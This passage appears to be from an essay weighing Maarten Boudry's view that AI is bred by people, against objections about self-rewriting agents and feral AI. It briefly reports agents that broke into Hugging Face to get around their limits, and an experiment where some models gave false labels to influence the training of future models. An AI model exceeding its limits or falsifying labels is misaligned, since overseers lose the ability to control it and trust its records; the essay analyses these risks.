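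Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI development is moving towards this kind of evolution. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object to his view by pointing to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves and pass on successful changes. Boudry replies that people set the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants, so people are still the breeders.

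Müller and colleagues also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk, which don't help the animals escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is weak reassurance, because a chess program can only play chess. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used general problem-solving skills to get around their limits.

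Boudry has a better answer to the objection that many different people now copy and modify AI. Thousands of breeders shaped dogs too, and their varied tastes produced many kinds of dog instead of one selfish kind. But breeders select for what they want themselves. People who liked flat faces bred pugs, many of which struggle to breathe. Boudry accepts that companies or criminals could breed harmful AI, much as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but the conflict would then be between people.

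If AI went feral, attempts to destroy it could select for the versions best at surviving, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues on this, but expects a long contest like the one against computer viruses, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders. He adds that predators rarely wipe out their prey, though he concedes that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction. His optimism therefore depends on the obedient systems remaining so and keeping up with the feral ones.

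It also depends on people continuing to do the breeding. Developers already use AI to produce training examples, grade answers and carry out research on later models. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, some models gave false labels to influence the training of future models. Developers who relied on such labels would still choose which behaviour to breed for, but they would base that choice on records the models had falsified.
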